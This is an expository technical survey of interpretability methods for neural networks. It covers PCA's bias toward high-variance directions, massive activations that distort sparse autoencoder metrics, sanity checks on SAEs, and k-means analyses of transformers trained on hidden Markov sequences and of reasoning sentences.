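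Ding and colleagues also tested whether hidden states on familiar inputs could predict performance on unfamiliar ones. They used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on familiar data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on shared words. The researchers measured the distance between each copy's hidden states and those of the best copy. The rank correlation between this distance and the difference in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. In a second set of BERT models, tested on two other kinds of unfamiliar input, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

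*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) cites work showing that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over many possible tasks. This makes CKA useful for general comparisons, but a trained network performs particular tasks, which may depend on directions that hardly affect the average. CKA can also be too sensitive to a single large component. In one of Raju's experiments, removing only the leading component lowered CKA to 0.27.

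Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks, has related problems. It measures whether the same pairs of inputs lie close together in both systems. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) proposes separating the dimensions before testing each one. This made it much easier to detect low-variance dimensions that RSA often missed, such as "fluffy/soft" in data about everyday objects.

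### Why variance is still a useful first guide

One simple response is whitening, which divides each component by its standard deviation so that they all have a variance of 1. This removes the bias towards large components, but it also removes PCA's only basis for ranking them and makes components that contain only noise as prominent as the rest. In the MLP with two outputs, at most two directions out of 64 can affect the answers directly, so treating all directions equally would mostly add irrelevant ones. Lampinen and colleagues give this as a reason not to ignore variance.

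Large components usually do matter. PCA found the easy feature, one of the two things the network computed, without labels or gradients. Variance can also influence what a network learns next. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Bakhtiari (2024) highlights this result in a commentary on the experiments because it connects the imbalance inside a network to later behaviour.

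One could object that "bias" is the wrong word for a difference with real causes and consequences. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the researcher's conclusions are biased in any case, because PCA and similar methods draw attention to only some of what the system computes. A finding about the easy feature is therefore correct but incomplete.

They also doubt that causal tests alone solve the problem. Researchers often use PCA, regression or clustering to decide which directions to patch, so they may never test the small ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. The same bias may affect sparse autoencoders, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state and large features contribute most to the error. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than sparse autoencoders at detecting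 concepts and steering models in one benchmark, but sometimes better at locating where a model represents something.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. PCA would reveal nothing meaningful in its internal values at any step, although the computation is perfectly systematic. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats. Later work has examined other ways that comparisons of hidden states can mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), for example, studies symmetries in the inputs.

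### Choosing directions by their effect

A better remedy is to rank directions by both size and sensitivity. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They first drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest. They then compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, for every input, and apply the SVD to the resulting matrix.

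Whitening is useful here because it makes the gradients account for how much each component varies. Dividing a component by its standard deviation √λ_i makes one unit of the new coordinate equal to √λ_i units of the old one, so the gradient becomes √λ_i × (g·v_i), the product in the earlier derivation. In the three-component example, the gradients are (6, 0, 0) for the easy score and (0, 1, 6) for the hard score. The SVD finds two directions whose span contains both gradients, so a two-dimensional simplification preserves both scores exactly, whereas PCA with two dimensions lost half of the hard answers.

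On a modular addition transformer and a small image classifier, the method found features that were more relevant to the computation than those from PCA. On two small language models, including GPT-2, it brought no substantial improvement, and the features were no easier to interpret. The method also takes a lot of computation. In a transformer, each gradient depends on a pair of features and a pair of token positions, and Bushnaq and colleagues had to use a random approximation to make the calculation feasible.

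The method can work better when the question is narrower. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its answers. It uses the SVD of gradients to find the directions that most affect the choice between answer labels. The part of a steering vector within those directions kept 96.3% of its effect on that choice. The rest made up 84.6% of the vector's squared length but kept only 1.0% of the effect. Random vectors within the same directions had a much weaker effect, so lying within those directions is not enough to give a vector a strong effect.

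Other methods need less computation or stronger assumptions. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) uses the size of gradients to choose which individual entries of the hidden state a smaller model should copy from a larger one. This takes little computation, but it can't pick out a direction that combines many entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes filtered PCA, which weights each input by a function of the output before computing the covariance. In an idealised model, this removes directions that don't affect the output. For more general networks, the researcher has to choose the function carefully and control the sampling error.

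All of these methods require the researcher to decide which output matters. Guda found that disturbing some high-variance directions changed a language model's text immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later. The many low-variance directions that remained had little direct connection to the next token, but they were necessary at every step. A researcher who ranked directions only by their effect on the next token would have discarded many of them.

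The ranking also depends on the sample. In the earlier network with hidden state (10a, b), one direction had no variance in the training data, so its size times the output's sensitivity to it was zero, however high that sensitivity was. Bushnaq and colleagues' method would drop that direction in the first step, as PCA does.

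## Language models in which one direction carries most of the variance

Variance can be far more lopsided in language models than in the network that learned an easy and a hard feature, where the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. This component contains almost no information about what the text means.

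### A few enormous values

One direction carries most of the variance because a few entries in the hidden states are huge. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these entries massive activations and report values up to 100,000 times as large as other entries. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay about the same whatever the text, so they work like constants built into the model.

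According to *House of Cards* (2024), queries tend to point towards the keys of tokens with massive activations and away from the keys of other tokens, so attention heads put much of their weight on a few nearly meaningless positions, called attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the rescaling step before attention turns the hidden states of the tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that weakening the sinks improved performance but removing them completely made it worse.

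A constant can dominate the variance because only some tokens have it. Suppose 1% of tokens lie at a distance of 100 from the rest, and the rest have a total variance of 1 around their average. The difference between the two groups contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, so about 99% of the variance lies along the line that joins them. If 0.1% of tokens lie at that distance instead, the share falls to 91%.

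The share of variance in one direction depends on how long the chunks of text are. For one layer of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The share falls because each chunk has only one first token, however long it is. Leaving out the first token reduces the share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, because other tokens have massive activations too.

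Training creates the imbalance. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance rises from 5% at the input to 93% in the fourth layer, and is down to 6% after the final rescaling. In three untrained copies, it never exceeds about 5%.

In a plot of the first two components, the tokens with massive activations form a distant group and all the others sit in a small patch. A simplified model that keeps only the first component explains 99.9% of the variance in Qwen but discards nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary sentence from another. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on hidden states for four tasks, such as recognising a review's sentiment. Average accuracy for Qwen was 86.2% with the full hidden state, 86.3% without the first component, and 38.7% with the first component alone. Random guessing would give about 35%.

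The model still needs this component. Replacing it with its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61, while doing the same to a random direction made almost no difference. But when Delisle and Tan used the average for the same position in the text, Llama's loss didn't change at all and GPT-2's hardly did. In those two models, what matters about the component is almost entirely determined by where a token stands. (Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44.)

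### Sparse autoencoders

The same imbalance affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual alternative to PCA. An SAE learns a long list of directions, called features, and writes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here *b* is a constant vector, the d's are the features, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any one hidden state. To find the coefficients, the SAE multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The TopK version then keeps only the *k* largest. Gradient descent adjusts the features and weights to reduce the reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 had 3,072 features, four times the number of entries in a hidden state, and used at most 64 for each hidden state.

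PCA fits the same formula if every hidden state uses the same *k* perpendicular directions and the coefficients can be negative. *k*-means also fits it if exactly one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0.

SAEs have so many features because of the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than its hidden states have entries, with only a few present in any one input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that if 100 of a million concepts are present at once, a suitable non-linear method could recover them from about 920 entries, while a linear method would need about 20,000. PCA is linear and can't have more components than there are entries, so it has to mix concepts. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on neutrino data, an SAE had separate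 features for two kinds of detector activity that PCA combined in its tenth component.

### Splitting the unexplained variance

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its variance explained, and massive activations can make this score almost meaningless. To see how, we can split the reconstruction error e = h − h′ into a part along the first principal component and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of *e* is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. The variance of the hidden states splits in the same way. If *w* is the first component's share of the variance, then

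U_total = w × U_first + (1 − w) × U_rest

where U_total is the unexplained share of all the variance, U_first is the unexplained share of the variance along the first component, and U_rest is the unexplained share of everything else.

An SAE reproduces the first component almost perfectly, because an error there would be very costly in training. Delisle and Tan found that errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. We can therefore drop the first term, which leaves

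U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 0.99888 and U_total is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. An SAE that reproduced only the first component would explain 99.89%. U_rest is 0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33, which means the SAE misses a third of the variance outside the first component.

| Model | First component's share | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside the first component |
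|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Of the nine models in this comparison, Qwen had the smallest total error but the largest error outside the first component. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's hidden states before training, the error outside the first component fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value.

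Many published SAEs are less affected because their makers leave out special tokens or rescale each hidden state first. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside the first component is typically only 2% to 5% larger than the total error. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as large. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs, rescaling the hidden states reduces the ratio between these two errors from 10.9 to 1.03.

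### Why the most important features did not recur

PCA gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, as long as their variances differ. An SAE starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model are the least stable across runs.

A feature's importance here is how much the language model's loss rises when the feature's coefficient is set to zero. A feature recurs if another run has a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, while the average for 50 features chosen at random would be 27.

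Two runs of an SAE can learn different features because there are infinitely many ways to build the first component. Suppose the first component is (1, 0, 0) and a token's hidden state is (12, 0, 0). A single feature along the first component could reconstruct this state. But the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a coefficient of 10, also add up to (12, 0, 0), because their second entries cancel. So do (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), with the same coefficients. If one run learns the first pair and another learns the second, both reconstruct the state perfectly, but the cosine similarity between any feature of one run and any feature of the other is only 0.36.

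These features also look very important. Removing (0.6, −0.8, 0) leaves (6, 8, 0), so the hidden state's second entry, which had been zero, now has a large error. This failed cancellation may sharply raise the language model's loss even if the feature represents nothing in the text. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each feature at right angles to the first component. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

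Only about 1% of each SAE's active features were of this kind, but in the worst-affected models they filled the top of the ranking. In the two models where the first component's share of the variance is smallest, 87% (Gemma-2-2B) and 92% (Gemma-2-9B) of the top 50 features recurred.

A penalty on the sum of the coefficients also makes the top features more stable. In the example, the pair needs coefficients that add up to 20, while a single aligned feature needs only 12. With a strong enough penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. The aligned feature can't fully explain this increase, because most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the first component, even though they now recurred.

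Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each hidden state's projection onto the first component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the projection back before the language model continues. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, the error outside the first component fell by a third, and the increase in loss from running the model on the SAE's reconstruction was 44% smaller. On tokens with massive activations, the original SAE had used about 63 of its 64 coefficients for features that helped build the first component. In other models, reconstruction improved by at most 5%.

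A researcher who has already trained an SAE can leave such features out of the ranking. This works about as well for recurrence and requires no retraining.

Even with the remedy, only 44% to 68% of features recurred when all features were counted rather than just the top 50. The instability also depends on how importance is tested. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value with another non-zero value that it takes elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any remedy, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Stable features are also not necessarily useful. Delisle and Tan tried to make the models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. Edits based on the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Leaving out the misleading features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

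### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Removing the first component makes variance explained more informative, but a high score still doesn't mean the features are right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active per vector.

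When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, which spreads its budget of coefficients over a batch of vectors, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Explaining 67% of the variance is not trivial for such data. The features point in all directions about equally, so 20 principal components would explain only about a quarter of it.

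With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. PCA has a similar bias against rare features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. One kept the features at their random starting directions, another let them move only slightly, and the third kept the weights that compute the coefficients random. On hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted versions scored close to the fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained ones on a test of whether another model could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits.

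The features in the second version could move more than "slightly" suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. The comparison is therefore better evidence that high values on the usual scores are easy to get than that trained SAEs learn nothing.

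### New combinations and new kinds of text

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on new combinations of features seen in training. In a small version of their set-up, features 1 and 2 occur together in the training data, and so do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do. A classifier has to detect feature 1 from the SAE's coefficients. Because feature 1 always comes with feature 2 in training, the classifier can do well by partly relying on feature 2, and it fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3. The two-feature network with *a* equal to *b* had the same problem.

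On artificial data, a method that knew the true features and searched for the best coefficients for each input was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, so the task is solvable. SAEs did no better than a linear classifier on the raw vectors, and more training data didn't help them. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's features but used that slower search for coefficients, the results barely improved, so the main problem was the features.

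Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for coefficients and updating the features, reached 92% on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear classifier. With 5,000 features, it also failed to find the right directions. No public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text, so it is unclear how often SAEs trained on language models fail in this way.

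In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied changes in the text itself. They trained SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They then tested both on financial filings, newer web pages and prompts designed to provoke false answers. On such text, the directions that account for most of the activations' size differ from those in the training data. Lim and colleagues call the distance between the two sets of directions a faithfulness gap. This gap is a property of the vectors, whereas the term has so far meant a drop in faithfulness.

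Their remedy uses about 2,000 hidden states from the new text. It rotates the features into the new leading directions, then refits them to reduce the reconstruction error. The whole process takes less than three seconds on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. The rotation alone closes the geometric gap completely, but in one test on GPT-2 it made the explanation worse. The effect of removing the most influential features fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on a normalised scale where higher is better. With both steps, the effect rose to 0.96, although part of the gap reopened.

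### PCA against its successors

In the same study, Lim and colleagues found a case where PCA, fitted to the prompts designed to provoke false answers, did better than a transcoder trained on ordinary text. The removal score in the table is the normalised drop in the model's output score after the 32 most influential features are removed, and higher is better. The change in loss is measured by running the model on the reconstruction, and lower is better.

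| Method | GPT-2: removal score | GPT-2: change in loss | Pythia-1.4B: removal score | Pythia-1.4B: change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcoder | 0.737 | 0.047 | 1.021 | 0.035 |
| PCA fitted to the new prompts | 0.910 | 0.081 | 1.364 | 0.058 |
| Adapted transcoder | 0.963 | 0.001 | 1.693 | 0.028 |

PCA beat the original transcoder on removal in both models, probably because PCA was fitted to the new prompts and the original transcoder was not. But PCA changed the loss more, and the transcoder that Lim and colleagues adapted to the same prompts did better than PCA on every measure. The removal test may also favour PCA, because one principal component tends to account for more of a vector than one sparse feature does.

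The reconstruction results depend on how many coefficients each method may use. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a PCA baseline that keeps every component. This baseline reconstructs hidden states perfectly, but it doesn't simplify them because it uses nearly all its coefficients for each one. Delisle and Tan gave both methods 64 coefficients and measured the unexplained variance outside the first component. One version of PCA used the same 64 components for every token, and the other chose the 64 largest for each token.

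| Model | PCA, same 64 components | PCA, 64 largest per token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

SAEs clearly outperformed PCA, even though they had to use some of their coefficients on the first component and PCA did not. Part of the difference is because SAEs choose components for each token. The rest is because they have more directions to choose from and those directions are fitted for this purpose.

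Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, are harder to outperform. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers averaged 94.6% accuracy with an SAE's coefficients, 95.6% with the raw hidden states and 95.8% with classical dictionary learning. The differences are small, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

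The gap can be much larger when the aim is to control a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of text scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so SAE features may not be the only reason for the lower score. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that supervised methods need a target defined in advance, whereas an SAE can help researchers look for concepts they had not thought to label.

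## A transformer trained on sequences with known hidden states

Researchers can check directly whether a simplification has found the right structure if they train a network on data from a process they designed. Hidden Markov models are convenient because they have a few separate states, like the automata extracted from recurrent networks, and the researcher knows every state and probability.

### A small hidden Markov model

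Suppose someone tosses one of two biased coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, this person keeps the same coin with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the heads and tails (the symbols). The coin in use is the hidden state, and the probabilities of keeping or switching make up the transition table. (In this section, "state" means a state of the Markov model, and "activation" means a vector inside the network.)

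The observer can't be certain which coin is in use but can calculate the probability of each, called the belief. If both coins are equally likely at first, one head raises the probability of coin A to 0.8. Allowing for a switch, the next toss uses coin A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the chance of another head is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the second toss is a head, the probability of coin A rises to 0.592/0.644 = 0.92. After a tail and then a head, it would be only 0.58, although the last toss is also a head.

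Predictions based on the belief about the hidden state are, on average, the best anyone can make from the tosses alone. Training a network to predict the next toss therefore favors computing something like this belief. The researcher can compare the network's activations with the true states and its predictions with the best possible ones.

### Recovering the transitions with k-means

*Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamics* (Abdullah X, 2026) turned this idea into a benchmark. Small transformers learned to predict sequences from Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. Abdullah X grouped their activations into four clusters with *k*-means, then counted the transitions between clusters in held-out test sequences to estimate a transition table. The error is the KL divergence between the rows of the estimated and true tables, after each cluster is matched to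 a state.

The benchmark's three settings differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The table shows the error in each, with five training runs per setting. One control repeats the analysis with shuffled cluster labels, and the other uses an untrained network.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
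| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, the trained network improves clearly on the shuffled labels, but the untrained network gets 98% of the same improvement, so almost none of it is evidence of learning. In the medium setting, the untrained network gets 63% of the improvement, which leaves a modest benefit from training. In the hard setting, both networks are close to the shuffled labels, and the untrained one is slightly better, probably by chance.

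This can happen in the coin example without any network. Suppose we treat heads as coin A and tails as coin B. Heads follows heads 64.4% of the time, while the person keeps the same coin 90% of the time, which gives an error of 0.17. If each coin landed on its favoured side 95% of the time, the error would be 0.02, and at 60% it would be 0.34. Shuffling the tosses would make every probability 50%, with an error of 0.37.

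Similar counting is possible with an untrained transformer because it gives each symbol its own random vector. In the easy setting, three of the four states each have their own main symbol, which they emit 72% to 78% of the time, and the fourth state emits one of two other symbols 66% of the time. If the six random vectors are about equally far apart and the four states are equally common, the best *k*-means clustering gives each of the three most common symbols its own cluster and merges the three rarest. The three most common are the main symbols of the first three states, and two of the three rarest are the ones the fourth state usually emits. The clusters therefore nearly match the states even though the network is untrained.

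In the hard setting, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time, so a single symbol reveals little about the state. A linear classifier still recovered the state from the trained network's activations 37.0% of the time, close to the best possible 38.0%. The *k*-means clusters matched the state only 29.1% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The failure therefore lies mostly in the clustering, and someone who looked only at the recovered transitions would wrongly conclude that the network had learned almost nothing about the states.

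Abdullah X also trained two-layer transformers with about 275,000 parameters on six other kinds of Markov model, with three training runs for each kind. In one kind, every state was almost equally likely to come next. The recovered transitions had an error of 0.027, the lowest of the six, but the clusters matched the true states 25.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. The error was low because a table of nearly equal probabilities is almost right for this kind of model.

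For a model with three states, clustering the vectors at the input gave an error of 0.122, compared with 0.107 after both layers. At the input, the network has not yet combined any symbols, so the *k*-means clusters mostly reflected the current symbol. Applying PCA before *k*-means made almost no difference.

### Swapping activations and forcing a state

Abdullah X tested whether the network uses the clusters, which a recovered transition table doesn't show, by patching in activations from other sequences. In the easy setting, the network's prediction changed by a KL divergence of 0.009 when the other sequence had the same state and 0.236 when it had a different state. The corresponding changes were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium setting, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one.

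In the easy setting, a change of state therefore had 27 times the effect, so the output depends on something that differs between the groups. That could be the last symbol rather than the state, since activations with different states mostly follow different symbols in this setting. In the hard setting, a change of state had three times the effect, but both effects were tiny.

The forcing test, which Abdullah X ran on the six other kinds of model, replaces the activation at one position with a cluster centre. The correct result is the prediction someone would make if they knew the state for certain. With the coins, if coin A is in use, the chance of a head on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The table shows how far the network's predictions were from the correct predictions on average.

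| Vector put into the network | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None (original activation) | 0.196 |
| Centre of the matching cluster | 0.053 |
| Average activation for the true state | 0.074 |
| Average of all cluster centres | 0.147 |
| Centre from shuffled labels | 0.157 |
| Random vector of similar size | 0.167 |
| Centre of a wrong cluster | 0.206 |

The cluster centre worked better than the average activation for the true state because it corresponds to a belief closer to the certainty that the test requires. After one toss, the belief in coin A is 0.8 following a head and 0.2 following a tail. A cluster of the activations that follow heads therefore has an average belief of 0.8. The average over all the occasions when coin A was in use includes the 20% that produced a tail, which lowers the average belief to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

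An untrained network makes meaningless predictions, so it could pass the forcing test only by luck. Passing is therefore better evidence of learning than the transition table is. But it shows only that the network has learned to make suitable predictions from these clusters, which may have existed before training. The comparison also slightly favours the clusters, because Abdullah X fitted them on the same set of sequences that the test data came from.

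Four clusters also describe a belief only crudely, because a belief can take many values. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from a Markov model with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear projection of the network's activations closely reproduced it. *k*-means would reduce such a fractal to a few points.

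### Clusters that exist before training

In a transformer, each layer adds to the current symbol's vector, so that vector can persist through the layers even if the weights are random. Recurrent networks also form clusters before training, but for a different reason, which Kolen (1994) explained in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*.

Suppose a network's activation is a number between 0 and 1. Reading the symbol 0 halves it, and reading 1 halves it and adds 0.5. After a 0 the activation is in the lower half of the range, and after a 1 it is in the upper half. The last two symbols determine which quarter it is in, and the last three determine which eighth. Strings with the same recent symbols therefore produce similar activations, wherever the network started. Each step halves the difference between two activations that read the same symbol, whereas the system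 in Kolen's 1993 critique doubled small differences at every step.

Kolen built networks with two units and random weights, and fed them strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language from psychology experiments. The activations formed clear clusters according to the last two symbols, which in this grammar determine the state of the automaton that generates the strings. The clusters therefore matched the states without any training. Earlier researchers had trained a network on the grammar and concluded that it had learned to represent the states. Kolen argued that the clusters were there from the start and that training mostly adjusts how the network turns them into outputs.

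In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková argue that the clusters are meaningful groups of recent histories, even in an untrained network. They prove this for networks in which each symbol multiplies the distance between any two activations by at most a constant C < 1. Networks that start with small weights meet this condition. If two strings share their last *r* symbols, their activations differ by at most Cʳ times the greatest possible distance. With C = 0.5, ten shared symbols bring the activations within a thousandth of that distance.

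Tiňo and colleagues then used the clusters for prediction. They let the network read a sequence as usual, grouped its activations with *k*-means, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. Unlike an extracted automaton, this method never feeds a cluster centre back into the network, so clustering errors can't build up. The table gives the average loss per symbol over ten runs, scaled so that guessing among the four symbols scores 1.

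| | Laser measurements | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The first task used data from a chaotic laser, where recent symbols are usually enough to predict the next one. Untrained networks already beat the Markov model, and training added little. The second task was a language of nested pairs, like two types of bracket, where a closing symbol may depend on one much earlier. Training brought the loss on this task close to the best possible value, 0.48. Because the benefit of training can vary this much between tasks, it is useful to have the two baselines that Tiňo and colleagues recommend for every trained network, a Markov model and an untrained network.

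The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In many cases, these judgements were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models.

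When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, the score fell to about the level of chance. Having a consistent vector for each word therefore seems to account for much of the score. In trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies still mostly responded to one or a few. The score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite two cases where trained and random networks were easy to tell apart, a one-layer language model and models trained on chess games.

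### Clusters of reasoning sentences

Researchers now use clustering to study the long reasoning that language models write before they answer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key and open a door. They averaged the activations over each sentence of its reasoning, reduced these averages to 100 principal components that kept 78% of the variance, and grouped the reduced averages into 12 clusters.

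Okcu and colleagues then compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid, working out a move or stating a conclusion. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, where 0 means the groupings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The clusters therefore don't correspond to these categories, and they refer to the clusters by number. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which gpt-oss-20b produced itself. In a sample also labelled by hand, only 32% of the sentences that the model had labelled as checking its work received the same label.

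The clusters were still somewhat related to the model's decisions. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move, to find the sentence after which its choice no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of these sentences, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same texts. Sentences from this cluster were also 1.64 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, whether the new move was better or worse.

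Those comparisons show that position can't fully explain the cluster, but the cluster could still reflect wording typical of a change of mind. A second clustering method, which excludes vectors outside any dense group, excluded 77% of the sentences. *k*-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, so many of its boundaries may cut through a continuous spread of activations.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice by patching, though without using the 12 clusters. Replacing a few directions in the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens never produced the intended move, and replacing those activations entirely produced it in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence that recommended another move worked much better, succeeding in 62.5% of cases even when the model was already at least 95% sure of its choice.

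Clustering the text itself can test whether activation clusters merely reflect the wording. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) did this for solutions to mathematics problems, using word frequencies. The text clusters agreed with the problems' topics much more than the activation clusters did, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.38 compared with 0.10 (about 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one). So the activations evidently don't just reflect word frequencies. But low agreement with topics doesn't establish the title's claim that the activations are organised by approach, because random clusters would agree with the topics even less.

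The way researchers prepare the activations can create patterns too. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses *k*-means to sort reasoning steps into seven clusters and treats their order as a Markov chain. It describes each step by the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that sums the contributions of all the steps so far. No contribution has negative eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of the sum can only stay the same or grow with each step. *k*-means may therefore sort the steps partly by their position in the text. The chain would then run from early clusters to late ones, even in an untrained model.

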